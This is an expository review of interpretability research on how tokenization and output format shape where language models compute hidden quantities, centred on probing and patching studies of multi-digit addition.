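# How output format and tokenization change when and where a language model computes hidden quantities

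## Tokens, positions and how hidden quantities are measured

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Software picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Chat assistants produce their answers this way. The pieces are called tokens, and they can be short words, fragments of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens by rules that developers fix before they train the model.

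To predict the next token correctly, a model often needs a value that isn't in the text so far, called a latent quantity. It may be a sum, the carry from one column of an addition to the next, the word that will end a line of verse, or a judgment that a statement is false. People can ask for the same latent quantity as a digit, a word, an option letter or a long reply, and they can phrase the question in many ways. A common assumption is that the model forms the value in one internal code however it is asked, and that the format affects only how the model expresses the value. Experiments, most from 2025 and 2026, test this assumption by finding when and where a model computes the value.

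### One sum, cut two ways

*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) uses the sum 347 + 231 = 578 to show how the tokenizer changes what a model receives and has to produce. Llama 3, Pythia and OLMo 2 treat a number like 347 as one token, so they receive four tokens (347, +, 231, =) and have to produce one (578). Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2 split numbers into digits, so they receive eight tokens (3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, =) and have to produce three (5, 7, 8).

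A forward pass is one run of the network, and it predicts only the next token. A model with whole-number tokens must therefore compute all three digits of 578 in a single pass. With digit tokens, the pass at the equals sign only has to produce the 5. The model can compute the 7 and the 8 in the next two passes, which also have the earlier digits as input. Baeumel and colleagues built a training experiment on this contrast.

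Tokenization granularity is the size of the pieces a tokenizer produces. Baeumel and colleagues call whole-number tokenization holistic and digit tokenization fragmented. These are idealized cases, and actual tokenizers often fall between them. *Convergent Evolution* (2026), for example, tested numbers up to 999,999, and the larger ones were split into two or three tokens each.

### Inside a forward pass

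A forward pass begins by turning each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then goes up through a stack of layers. Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a model that Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, took apart, has 36 of them. Each layer does two jobs. Attention copies information into a position from the positions before it, and then a feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to what is already there:

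state after the layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original vector and everything earlier layers have added. Information stays in the stream until a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

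Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The vectors at 3, 4 and 7 therefore cannot contain information about 231, and they do not change when later tokens arrive, so the model can combine the two numbers only from the 2 of 231 onwards.

A model's computation can be pictured as a grid with a column for each position and a row for each layer. In a 36-layer model, the eight-token version of the question fills 288 cells and the four-token version fills 144. Each token that the model writes and then takes back as input adds a column. "When" a model computes a latent quantity refers to the token at which it does so, and whether that comes before the answer begins or partway through it. "Where" refers to the layer, the position and the components involved, such as single attention heads. The two overlap because a position is both a place in the grid and a point in the order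 of the text.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, studied when and where Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, computes sums of the form A + B + C. They replaced the state at each position after fifteen layers with an average over other sums that have the same token in that position, which erases any information the position had gathered about the other numbers. Accuracy barely fell, but it collapsed when they did the same after sixteen layers. Next they let only the final token take in information from the other tokens, and for just two layers, after which it had to complete the computation without them. This stripped-down model still got 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right. For these sums, computation at the last token in the upper half of the network is therefore enough. But on A − B + C, which Llama-3-8B mostly gets wrong anyway, the stripped-down model got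 only 31% of the sums that the full model gets right.

### Probes, patching, circuits and steering

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a latent quantity from the model's internal state. To test whether the tens digit of a sum can be read at the equals sign, for example, the researcher records the state there for many sums, labels each with its tens digit, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest, where guessing would be right one time in ten. Most probes are linear, which means they use only weighted sums of the entries in the state vector. *Convergent Evolution* applied linear probes to the last token of multi-token numbers, in a middle layer, and read the remainder after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100 almost perfectly. For the remainder after division by 7, the probes did no better than chance in the smaller models. Baeumel and colleagues point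 out that a failed probe does not prove the information is absent, since it may be there in a form the classifier cannot detect.

Activation patching changes the model's internal state instead of reading it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal states, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting the state at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the output depends on that state for the landmark's identity. Repeating this at every layer and position shows which states the output depends on.

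The map shows only where the model represents what differs between the two prompts. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model represents the sentence's language but not the landmark, which is the same in both. The direction of the patch also matters. Copying a state from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying from the corrupted run into the intact one tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results, for instance when either of two components can do the same job without the other.

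A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that reproduces its behaviour on a task. A standard task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with Mary. Researchers disable everything outside the candidate circuit and measure how much of the behaviour survives, a score known as faithfulness. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, define it as

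f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the margin by which the correct answer outscores a wrong one, G is the full model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the empty circuit, where states from a different prompt replace the model's own. If the margin is 5 for the full model, 1 for the empty circuit and 4.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.9. The score can go above 1, when the circuit's margin is larger than the full model's, and below 0. Mamidanna and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of the full model's correct answers that the reduced model also gets right, so faithfulness figures from different studies are not always comparable.

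A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's internal state to push its output towards a concept or behaviour. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method. To steer a model towards honesty, researchers average its internal states over prompts that elicit honest replies, subtract the average over prompts that elicit dishonest ones, and add a multiple of the difference to the residual stream while the model writes.

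### Readable does not mean used

A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer models to close nested brackets in the right order, as in ([{}]). Probes could read depth, the number of brackets open at each point; on the harder versions of the task, predicted and true depth correlated at 0.67. Yet deleting the directions that carried depth did not reduce those models' accuracy. Cutting a single attention link, from a closing bracket to the opening bracket it must match, lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link. Further tests showed that depth does play some part in directing that link.

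A state can also affect a model's answer even when it is hard to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects and found that probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer states, although patching those states flipped the answer.

Larger language models also show this gap between what a probe can read and what changes behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a truth probe into features, which are directions that a separate network extracts from the model's internal states. Disabling the features most closely aligned with the probe flipped the model's behaviour about a third as often as disabling features chosen by taking their activity into account. In every model that *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) tested, the best direction for reading a concept differed from the best direction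 for steering it.

### Four things that go by the name of format

Researchers use "format" for at least four different things.

| What varies | Example | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording or notation of the question | 0.5 or 1/2; 12 or twelve | The value and the correct answer |
| Token splitting | 578 as one token, or as 5, 7, 8 | The written text |
| Answer type | A count as 142, in words, or as 0 1 4 2 | The thing to work out |
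| Amount of text before the answer | The bare answer, or written-out reasoning first | The question |

The notation pairs come from *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), which includes only exact equivalents. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) found in *1,729 vs. १७२९* that accuracy drops substantially when the same arithmetic is written in less common numerals, though including worked examples or a key to the numerals in the prompt closes much of the gap. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) varied the answer type by requesting the same count as an integer, in English words, as four spaced digits, or as its last digit alone. Wei and colleagues asked for a country's continent as a noun (Africa), an adjective (African) or an arbitrary code.

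These changes are hard to make one at a time. Writing "twelve" for 12 changes the notation and usually the tokens as well. Asking for 142 in words lengthens the answer, which gives the model more forward passes before it finishes. Asking for only the last digit requires less information than asking for the whole count, and a random guess is right one time in ten. Token splitting is the only item in the table that can vary while the text stays the same, but a finished model normally comes with one tokenizer for input and output, so researchers must either train their own models or compare models that differ in many other ways.

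Models also ignore format instructions. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, three models wrote 0 0 0 11 where the instruction called for 0 0 1 1. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) asked for direct answers inside a box, but Qwen3.5-122B-A10B usually gave just the answer, a few tokens long, without the box. A strict scorer rejects such replies even when the value is right, so its accuracy figure reflects whether the model followed the format.

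### Three strengths of the format-independence claim

"The model has one representation of this concept, whatever the format" can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The weakest version holds that the information is readable in every format, which can be tested with a separate probe for each format. This version holds fairly well for number size. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026), linear probes trained on Mistral-7B recovered a number's approximate magnitude in both decimal and scientific notation. The correlation was lower, at 0.71, on numbers from real scientific papers.

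A stronger version of this claim adds that the information lies along the same direction in every format, so a probe fitted on one format works on another without refitting. Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) makes a similarly strong claim, that number representations are consistent regardless of context or layer. Other concepts look much less stable. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied the direction that separates prompts announcing a test from prompts of ordinary use, keeping the task text identical while varying the framing around it. Directions from different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995 when the framing was the same, but directions from different framings had a cosine of only 0.37.

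*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that adding an instruction to judge correctness made the truth direction on factual tasks nearly perpendicular to the one found without it, while rewording the instruction barely changed the direction. *From Stories to Features* (2026) found that, across 1,036 concept pairs, changing the prompt format moves the concept vectors largely together, with ten directions accounting for 71–75% of the movement. A low cosine between formats therefore need not mean that the change is specific to each concept, and a single correction might repair many probes.

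The strongest version of the claim is that the same components compute the value and use it in every format. Testing this requires intervening on the model, for example by patching a state from a run on "347 + 231 =" into a run on a sum written in words, or by trying a circuit found in one format on another. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the stronger claims are either all true or all false. It selected attention heads in two ways, by their causal effect on the answer and by how well their activity grouped prompts by concept across formats. Vectors from the heads selected for causal effect clustered by format, while vectors from the other set clustered by concept. A model can therefore have a fairly format-independent representation that is not the main cause of its answers.

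Differences between circuits do not by themselves refute the strongest version. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections, but those found only for one frequency range also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

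## Theory and training experiments: what each output token must settle

Developers train a language model by having it predict each next token in a large body of text and scoring the prediction. The score, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks. After each batch of text, software changes the model's weights slightly to reduce the loss.

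Baeumel and colleagues start from the fact that each loss term concerns exactly one token. Training on whole-number tokens is therefore a different learning problem from training on digit tokens, even if the text is the same. They call this view output supervision and contrast it with the usual view that tokenization is a matter of input, which also prevails in the 120 papers on numerical reasoning they surveyed.

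### One choice in a thousand or three choices in ten

To answer 347 + 231, a model with whole-number tokens has to pick 578 from a thousand numbers in one pass, while a model with digit tokens picks one of ten digits in each of three passes. A random guess at the full answer is right one time in 1,000 for either model. The total loss from guessing is also the same, since ln 1000 = 3 × ln 10 ≈ 6.91. The two models differ in how the training signal is distributed over the answer.

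Suppose the correct answer is 578, and a model gives it 1% probability and gives 579 the other 99%. If the whole number is one token, the loss is 4.6, the negative logarithm of 0.01, and it would be the same if the 99% were on 123. If each digit is a token, the 4.6 comes entirely from the last digit, so the loss at each position shows which digit was wrong. If the 99% were on 123 instead, the 4.6 would come entirely from the first digit. The later digits would add no loss because during training the model receives the correct earlier digits as input, whatever it predicted.

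Whole-number training can reward a model for getting the size of the answer roughly right before it gets the last digit. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the ten numbers from 570 to 579, its loss is 2.30 with either kind of token, a third of the loss from pure guessing. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that whole-number training gives no partial credit for correct digits, which is true of confident mistakes like 579 but not of a model that has narrowed the answer down.

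A long list of output options does not seem to be a problem in itself. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) trained small models on text split into bytes, which have 256 possible values, and added output options that were never correct. Going from 256 to 4,096 options left the loss practically unchanged, at 2.26. Baeumel and colleagues gave all their models the same list of 1,003 tokens, so the digit models also chose from the full list in every pass. The whole-number models differed because they had to distinguish between a thousand possible correct answers.

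### What the loss rewards and what the sum requires

Baeumel and colleagues use this argument to derive the minimal computation hypothesis, which holds that models compute what the current output token requires and are under no direct pressure to compute more. It predicts that a probe of the internal state at the equals sign will find only the first digit of the answer if the model writes one digit per token, but all the digits if it writes the whole number as a single token.

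The hypothesis concerns what training rewards, which can be less than what the task requires. Addition written in the usual order, from left to right, is an example. In 347 + 256 = 603, a model has to produce the 6 first, but the hundreds digits add up to only 5. The model needs the carry from the tens, and because the tens digits add up to only 9, that carry depends on the one from the units, where 7 + 6 = 13. The first digit doesn't always depend on the units. In 347 + 286 = 633, the tens would carry anyway, since 4 + 8 is already 12.

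Such cases are common enough to matter. If all digits are random, 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits add up to 10 or more, so the units carry with probability 0.45. The tens carry if their digits add up to 10 or more, or if they add up to exactly 9 and the units carry:

0.45 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.495

A model that ignored both lower columns and always assumed no carry would get the first digit wrong in almost half of all sums. If it looked at the tens but ignored the units, it would be wrong in only 4.5%. The middle column therefore matters far more to the first digit than the last column does. (Baeumel and colleagues drew the answer at random first and then the operands, which lowers the two carry rates to about 0.44 and 0.41.)

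Writing the units first removes the need to look ahead. The model writes 3, then 3, then 6, and each digit depends only on its own column and the columns already processed. The model can recover the carry from what it has written, because a units digit of 3, smaller than the 7 that went into it, means that the column overflowed. In this order, the loss at each step rewards everything the step requires, whereas in the usual order the first step requires a carry that no loss term directly targets.

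### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In a digit model, the losses on the later digits depend on the state at the equals sign, because later passes attend to it. Ordinary training takes this dependence into account through the gradient, which measures how the loss would change with each weight. Baeumel and colleagues write that the model gets no gradient reward at the equals sign for already representing the later digits, but this is correct only for the loss computed at the equals sign.

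Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, had already worked this out. The full gradient is a sum over pairs of positions:

total gradient = sum over all i and all j ≥ i of (effect on the loss at j of the weights as used at i)

The terms with j = i train each position to predict its own next token. The terms with j > i train it to be useful to later positions, so a model can learn to compute information at one position that helps only with later tokens. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. In their alternative, breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the present token, and the same information happens to be useful in later passes. A probe can find information about later tokens in both cases, so probing alone cannot distinguish them.

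They tested this by training models with the j > i terms removed, which they call myopic training. A myopic model can still read its earlier states, but training never shapes those states for later use. The performance gap between it and an ordinary model shows how much pre-caching helps.

Pre-caching greatly lowered the loss in one synthetic task. Each position received a random number x and, with probability p, a flag. The model had to repeat x at unflagged positions and, at flagged ones, output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. That sum is hard to compute in one pass unless the model has already computed the sine at each of those positions. Even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the sines are never needed, ordinary two-layer models learned to compute them in advance. Their normalized loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for myopic models and 1.26 for a model that always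 outputs zero.

The benefit was much smaller with ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture, which reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A model that could not use earlier tokens reached only 5.33, so most of the value of earlier states came from breadcrumbs. In Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, myopic training increased the loss more as model size grew.

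Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger increase in loss from myopic training, using much smaller models. On simple children's stories, tiny models reached a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, although probes for parts of speech and other syntax worked about equally well on both. The effect evidently depends on the text and training set-up as well as model size.

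Rofin and colleagues also describe a third way a model can come to represent something it doesn't need for predicting the next token, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at one position also runs at the others. They traced all three routes in a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, where some squares don't affect which moves are legal next. The loss on the next move had no measurable effect on the model's representation of those squares. Pre-caching and circuit sharing did contribute, and the model still represented those squares, though less accurately than the squares that affected which moves were legal.

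The minimal computation hypothesis therefore does not follow from the form of the loss. A digit model could learn to compute all of 578 at the equals sign, because gradients from the losses on the 7 and the 8 reach that position. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on whether computing early helps. In the sine task, the last pass could not do all the work by itself, but in three-digit addition with the units first, each pass can easily compute its own digit from the question. In natural text, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* finds that larger models plan more, but seldom far ahead.

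### The two-by-two experiment

Baeumel and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on three-digit addition with sums no greater than 999. To separate the effect of the input format from that of the output format, they used all four combinations of digit or whole-number input and digit or whole-number output. One model received 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, = and had to produce 578 as a single token. Another received 347, +, 231, = and had to produce 5, 7, 8 as separate tokens.

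The models had four layers and about 3.4 million parameters, and differed only in how the numbers were split. Baeumel and colleagues computed the loss only on the answer, so all the training signal came from the output tokens. They reversed all numbers so the units came first. For each of the four combinations, they ran 18 training settings with 10 random seeds each, for a total of 720 runs. Each run lasted up to 200,000 steps, with 256 sums per step.

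Under the best single setting, models that output numbers digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, while models that output each number whole did not converge reliably across seeds. Models with the same output format had similar-looking training curves, regardless of input format. Baeumel and colleagues take this as evidence that the difficulty comes from the output side.

They then trained probes on the five most accurate checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) for each combination. The probes predicted the units, tens or hundreds digit of the answer from the model's state at the equals sign after each of the four layers.

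The results fit both predictions. In the models that wrote digits, linear probes could recover the units digit, which comes first in this order, but in the last layer they got only 11% or 12% of the tens digits right, barely better than guessing. In the models that wrote whole numbers, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer, though they did less well on the units digit in the model that also read whole numbers. Small neural networks used as probes gave broadly the same result, except that they had some success with the later digits in the middle layers of the model that read whole numbers and wrote digits. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that these probes were partly doing the addition themselves, because their success disappeared by the last layer.

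A model about to write 578 as one token must have a state that distinguishes it from 577 and 478. That state must encode all three digits in some form, so predicting that probes would find them was less risky than predicting that probes would not find later digits in the digit models. The second result is more informative, because pre-caching could have put the later digits there, but a failed probe does not prove that the information is absent. Baeumel and colleagues also did not alter any internal states in this experiment, so it does not show whether the models use the information that probes can decode.

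### How much the input matters

The accuracies of the selected checkpoints are less one-sided than the training curves. The table shows the average share of test sums that these checkpoints got entirely right.

| | Writes digits | Writes whole numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Reads digits | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| Reads whole numbers | 0.986 | 0.853 |

Among the best checkpoints, splitting numbers into digits in either the input or the output was enough for good performance, and only the model with whole numbers on both sides did clearly worse than the rest. Input format therefore mattered as well as output format. When the model writes whole numbers (right-hand column), reading digits instead of whole numbers raises accuracy from 0.853 to 0.989. That gain is as large as the one from writing digits instead of whole numbers when the model reads whole numbers (bottom row). When the model writes digits (left-hand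 column), input format makes little difference.

These are the best few of 180 runs for each combination, so they show what a model can reach, not what it usually reaches. On what it usually reaches, the training curves still favour Baeumel and colleagues' reading. The averages also depend on which runs are included. In a rerun with the most significant digit first, the model with whole numbers on both sides scored 0.899 over its four best checkpoints. Digit order cannot matter to this model, because turning 347 into 743 only renames a token, so the difference between 0.853 and 0.899 must come from the choice of runs. The model that read digits and wrote whole numbers scored 0.957 in the rerun, so digit input still had an advantage, but a smaller one.

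The model with whole numbers on both sides got the hundreds digit right in 96.4% of sums, the tens digit in 92.2% and the units digit in only 85.7%. About three quarters of its wrong answers still had the right hundreds digit, while almost none had the right units digit. So the model had learned roughly how large the answer was without learning all of its digits, a kind of partial success that whole-number training can reward.

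### The same experiment with the largest digit first

Baeumel and colleagues used the rerun to separate what the loss rewards from what the task requires. With the most significant digit first, the loss at the equals sign still covers only one digit, but that digit now depends on a carry from columns the model has not yet written. If the task's requirements affect what the model computes, probes should now find some information about the later digits. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes in the last layer for the two kinds of model that write digits.

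| Model | Second digit, units first | Second digit, largest first | Third digit, units first | Third digit, largest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads digits, writes digits | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Reads whole numbers, writes digits | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.56 |

The second digit is the tens digit in both orders, and in both models it was much easier to read when the first digit depended on it. The third digit was still harder to read than the second. We would expect this if the models computed only what the first digit required, because the units column determines the first digit in only one sum in ten.

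Baeumel and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model represents something about the tens because it cannot get the hundreds right otherwise. The results fit this only in part. To write the first digit, the model needs only whether the tens column carries, not the tens digit itself. With random digits, someone who knew only whether the column carries could name the tens digit correctly about 19% of the time, by guessing 0 if it does and 9 if it doesn't. The tens digit is readable more often than that in both models, and far more often in one. It could still be a by-product of computing the carry, because the natural way to find out whether a column carries is to add it up. This explanation works less well for the units digit, which is readable 56% of the time in a model that rarely needs it for the first digit.

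Pre-caching could also explain the result, because Baeumel and colleagues trained their models in the ordinary way, so the losses on the later digits could shape the state at the equals sign. Repeating the experiment with myopic training would show which explanation is right, since later digits that were still readable from that state would be breadcrumbs.

The output-based account also has trouble explaining why probes recover the tens digit correctly 29% of the time in one model and 69% in the other. Both models write the same digits in the same order and receive the same kind of loss. The checkpoints were all perfectly accurate and came from runs with the same learning rate and weight decay. The models do differ in how they read the question.

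One possible reason is that attention can bring all three digits of a whole-number token to the equals sign at once, while a model that reads digits must fetch them separately. But the same whole-number input gave only 0.12 with the units first. Reading whole numbers therefore seems to affect how much the model computes early once looking ahead helps with the task.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that some tasks might be hard to learn or brittle when they require extra information that no loss term trains the model to resolve fully. This caused no visible harm in their own experiment, where the best checkpoints of both digit-writing models got every test sum right when writing the most significant digit first.

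### Tokenizers and the code for numbers

*Convergent Evolution* tested how the tokenizer affects the vectors that a model learns for number tokens. It trained models on addition with numbers of up to six digits, using two tokenizers. One cut numbers into chunks of up to three digits, as Llama 3's does, so a six-digit number took two tokens. The other gave most numbers a single token.

With the three-digit chunks, the models' vectors developed components that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, and linear probes could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10. With single tokens, the vectors lacked these components and the probes could not read the remainders.

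The explanation offered for this is about the output. When a sum takes several tokens, each chunk of the answer wraps around at 1,000. In 347,286 + 231,900 = 579,186, the lower chunks add up to 1,186, so the model has to write 186 and carry 1. Each output token is a remainder:

output chunk = (first chunk + second chunk + carry) mod 1000

Since 2, 5 and 10 divide 1,000, a number's remainder when divided by 1,000 determines its remainders for 2, 5 and 10. The models used the same table of vectors to read and write tokens, so what they had to output directly shaped that table. When the whole sum is one token, the sum doesn't wrap around, and the model can learn the answers in other ways.

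A tokenizer with single tokens for six-digit numbers also has a much larger vocabulary, so each number appears far less often in training, which could also explain the failure. *Convergent Evolution* avoids this problem in a second comparison, which trained 300-million-parameter models on two addition tasks with the same thousand number tokens. In one task, the numbers had up to nine digits and took up to three tokens each. In the other, the numbers and their sums were at most 999. The nine-digit task produced the periodic code with both training algorithms tried. The three-digit task did not, and what the models learned varied with the algorithm and the random seed. With one algorithm, the model learned to solve new sums under one seed but never did under the other.

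These models were almost ninety times as large as Baeumel and colleagues' whole-number models, which had trouble with the same three-digit task. So the unreliability of whole-number addition is not just a result of using tiny networks. The nine-digit models learned smoothly to near-perfect accuracy, although they wrote the most significant chunk first and so needed a carry from chunks they had not yet written. This is further evidence that needing to look ahead doesn't by itself make addition hard to learn.

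Wrapping around does not always produce a periodic code. Models that added in base 15 learned to separate numbers by their remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15, as the explanation predicts, but models that added in base 16 learned no such code. According to *Convergent Evolution*, this is because 16, unlike 10 and 15, is not a product of two smaller numbers with no common factor, so the model cannot split the problem into smaller independent ones.

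In all of these runs, the tokenizer changed both the input and the output, so the results show that token size can change how a model represents numbers internally, but not that the output is responsible. The measurements were also of the vectors for the number tokens, so they do not show at which position a model computes a sum.

### Whether the effect depends on model size

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Tokenized Transformer*, tested coarser input and coarser output separately on a different task and found that coarser output can help or hurt, depending on model size. They trained GPT-2-style models to produce strings that follow a formal grammar with a three-character alphabet. In one version, the model received the last three characters at each position as a single unit but still predicted one character. In the other, it received single characters but had to predict the next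 three as a unit, and the software kept only the first of the three.

Larger input units helped models of every size, while larger output units helped models with 85 million parameters but hurt those with 2.4 million. Huang and colleagues suggest that predicting larger units gives a more detailed training signal, which large models can use but which burdens small ones.

This supports Baeumel and colleagues' main point, that the size of the output unit changes the learning problem independently of the input. It also makes their result harder to extend to larger models, because their networks, with 3.4 million parameters, are close to the size at which coarser output did harm. The input has opposite effects in the two studies, possibly because Huang and colleagues kept one position for each character, while whole-number tokens leave the model with fewer positions.

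Baeumel and colleagues say they cannot predict how large the effect is in production models, and they limit their argument to standard next-token training. Many current models are further trained with rewards for complete solutions, and many write out intermediate results before they answer. Both practices change what a model has to settle in a single pass. For larger models, they cite digit-specific circuits in models with whole-number tokens, but this evidence is indirect because those models use the same tokenizer for input and output.

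## Comparisons of existing models that split numbers differently

Developers have never settled on one way to split numbers, so researchers can compare finished models that use single digits with ones that use longer pieces. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and Qwen among those with one token per digit. OpenAI's recent open models and the newer Llama models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits. Models from 2026 still differ, with Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 splitting numbers strictly into digits and IBM's Granite 4.2 using pieces of up to three digits (Sah, 2026, *A CPU Inside an LLM*).

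Comparisons of existing models are natural experiments, because the developers chose the tokenizers and researchers only observe the results. The models also differ in other ways, so a difference in their behavior may not come from the tokenizer. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B are close in size, but they differ in training data, number of layers and many design details. Meta's switch from digit tokens in Llama 2 to three-digit tokens in Llama 3 came with other changes too. And because each model uses one tokenizer for both question and answer, these comparisons can't separate the effect of splitting numbers differently in the question from the effect of doing so in the answer, the way the two-by-two experiment did.

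A difference in accuracy between two such models is therefore weak evidence about the effect of tokenization. A comparison is more useful when theory predicts a specific internal difference that the other factors are unlikely to produce.

### Separate neurons for hundreds, tens and units

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, searched four models for feed-forward neurons that deal with one column of a sum. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B have a single token for each whole number up to 999, while Gemma 2 9B has a separate token for each digit. All four models got at least 98.5% of the problems right.

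Baeumel and colleagues tested models on 1,000 additions and 1,000 subtractions of three-digit numbers in which no column carried. For each digit column, they scored each neuron in the layers after attention has brought the numbers to the last token, which happens at layer 15 or 16 in Llama 3 8B. A neuron gets a high score for the units column if its activation is similar across sums with the same units digits, such as 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, and different when the units digits are different. The neurons that scored above a threshold for a column formed that column's group. In Llama 3 8B, 60.3% of the neurons in an average layer belonged to one of the groups, and the groups overlapped little.

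To test whether the groups produce the digits, they used activation patching on pairs of problems such as 123 + 456 = 579 and 123 + 562 = 685. They copied one group's activations from the second run into the first. If each group produces its own digit, copying the units group should change the answer from 579 to 575, and copying the hundreds group should change it to 679. The table shows how often the answer changed to exactly the predicted number in 200 additions.

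| Model | Units group | Tens group | Hundreds group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

In subtraction, the rates ranged from 7.5% for the tens in Llama 3 70B to 64% for the units in OLMo 2. All these figures are for the best of seven thresholds, so they are somewhat inflated.

The swaps mostly changed the intended digit, but they also had other effects. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the hundreds group raised the probability of the predicted sum from 0.23% to 45.79%. The original answer's probability fell by 77 percentage points, but the combined probability of all mixtures of the two answers' digits rose by only 52. The other 25 points went to outputs that fit neither answer, so the swap must have disturbed something else. In Llama 3 70B, the original answer's probability fell by only 29 to 41 points, which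 suggests that the groups capture less of what that model does.

With whole-number tokens, a model must compute all three digits in one pass, but it doesn't need separate neurons for each digit. The token 578 isn't marked as a 5, a 7 and an 8, so the models could have learned to estimate the size of the answer and then refine it instead. Some neurons respond to a range of sizes, but the range tends to match a digit. One neuron in the hundreds group responds to results from 900 to 999, and one in the units group responds to even results.

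The neurons also depend on the operation. In Llama 3 8B, addition and subtraction shared about 19% of the 100 highest-scoring neurons per layer for the units digit, 9% for the tens and 20% for the hundreds. The model therefore has no single set of neurons for the units digit of the answer, even when the format is the same.

Carries seem to be handled outside the units group. Baeumel and colleagues took 347 + 231 = 578 and swapped in the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where the units add up to 12. If the group also held the carry, the answer should become 582. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, so the swap transferred the new digit without the carry.

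### What Gemma 2 9B showed instead

In Gemma 2 9B, the same search at the equals sign gave very different results. The hundreds group contained 70–90% of the neurons in an average layer and continued to the last layer. The tens group was large only from layer 28 to layer 31, then shrank sharply. There was no units group because no neuron reached the threshold.

This fits the minimal computation hypothesis. Gemma writes the hundreds digit first, and it may also need the tens to check for a carry, even though the sums in this experiment never had one. In their later paper on output supervision, Baeumel and colleagues describe digit-token models as having only one pathway, but the short-lived tens group amounts to a partial second one.

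Gemma is only one model, and the patching test adds little here because swapping a group that contains most of a layer's neurons is bound to change the answer. The search also covered only the equals sign, so it does not show where the model computes the units. Still, the usual confounds don't explain the result well. Different training data could easily make a model better or worse at arithmetic, but it is harder to see why it would leave a model that gets 98.5% of additions right with no neuron responsive to the units at the equals sign.

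### Looking one digit ahead

The brief tens group matches an earlier result by some of the same researchers. In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann studied why language models have difficulty adding several numbers at once. According to Baeumel and colleagues' summary, models work out one digit beyond what they are about to write, to allow for a carry, but no more.

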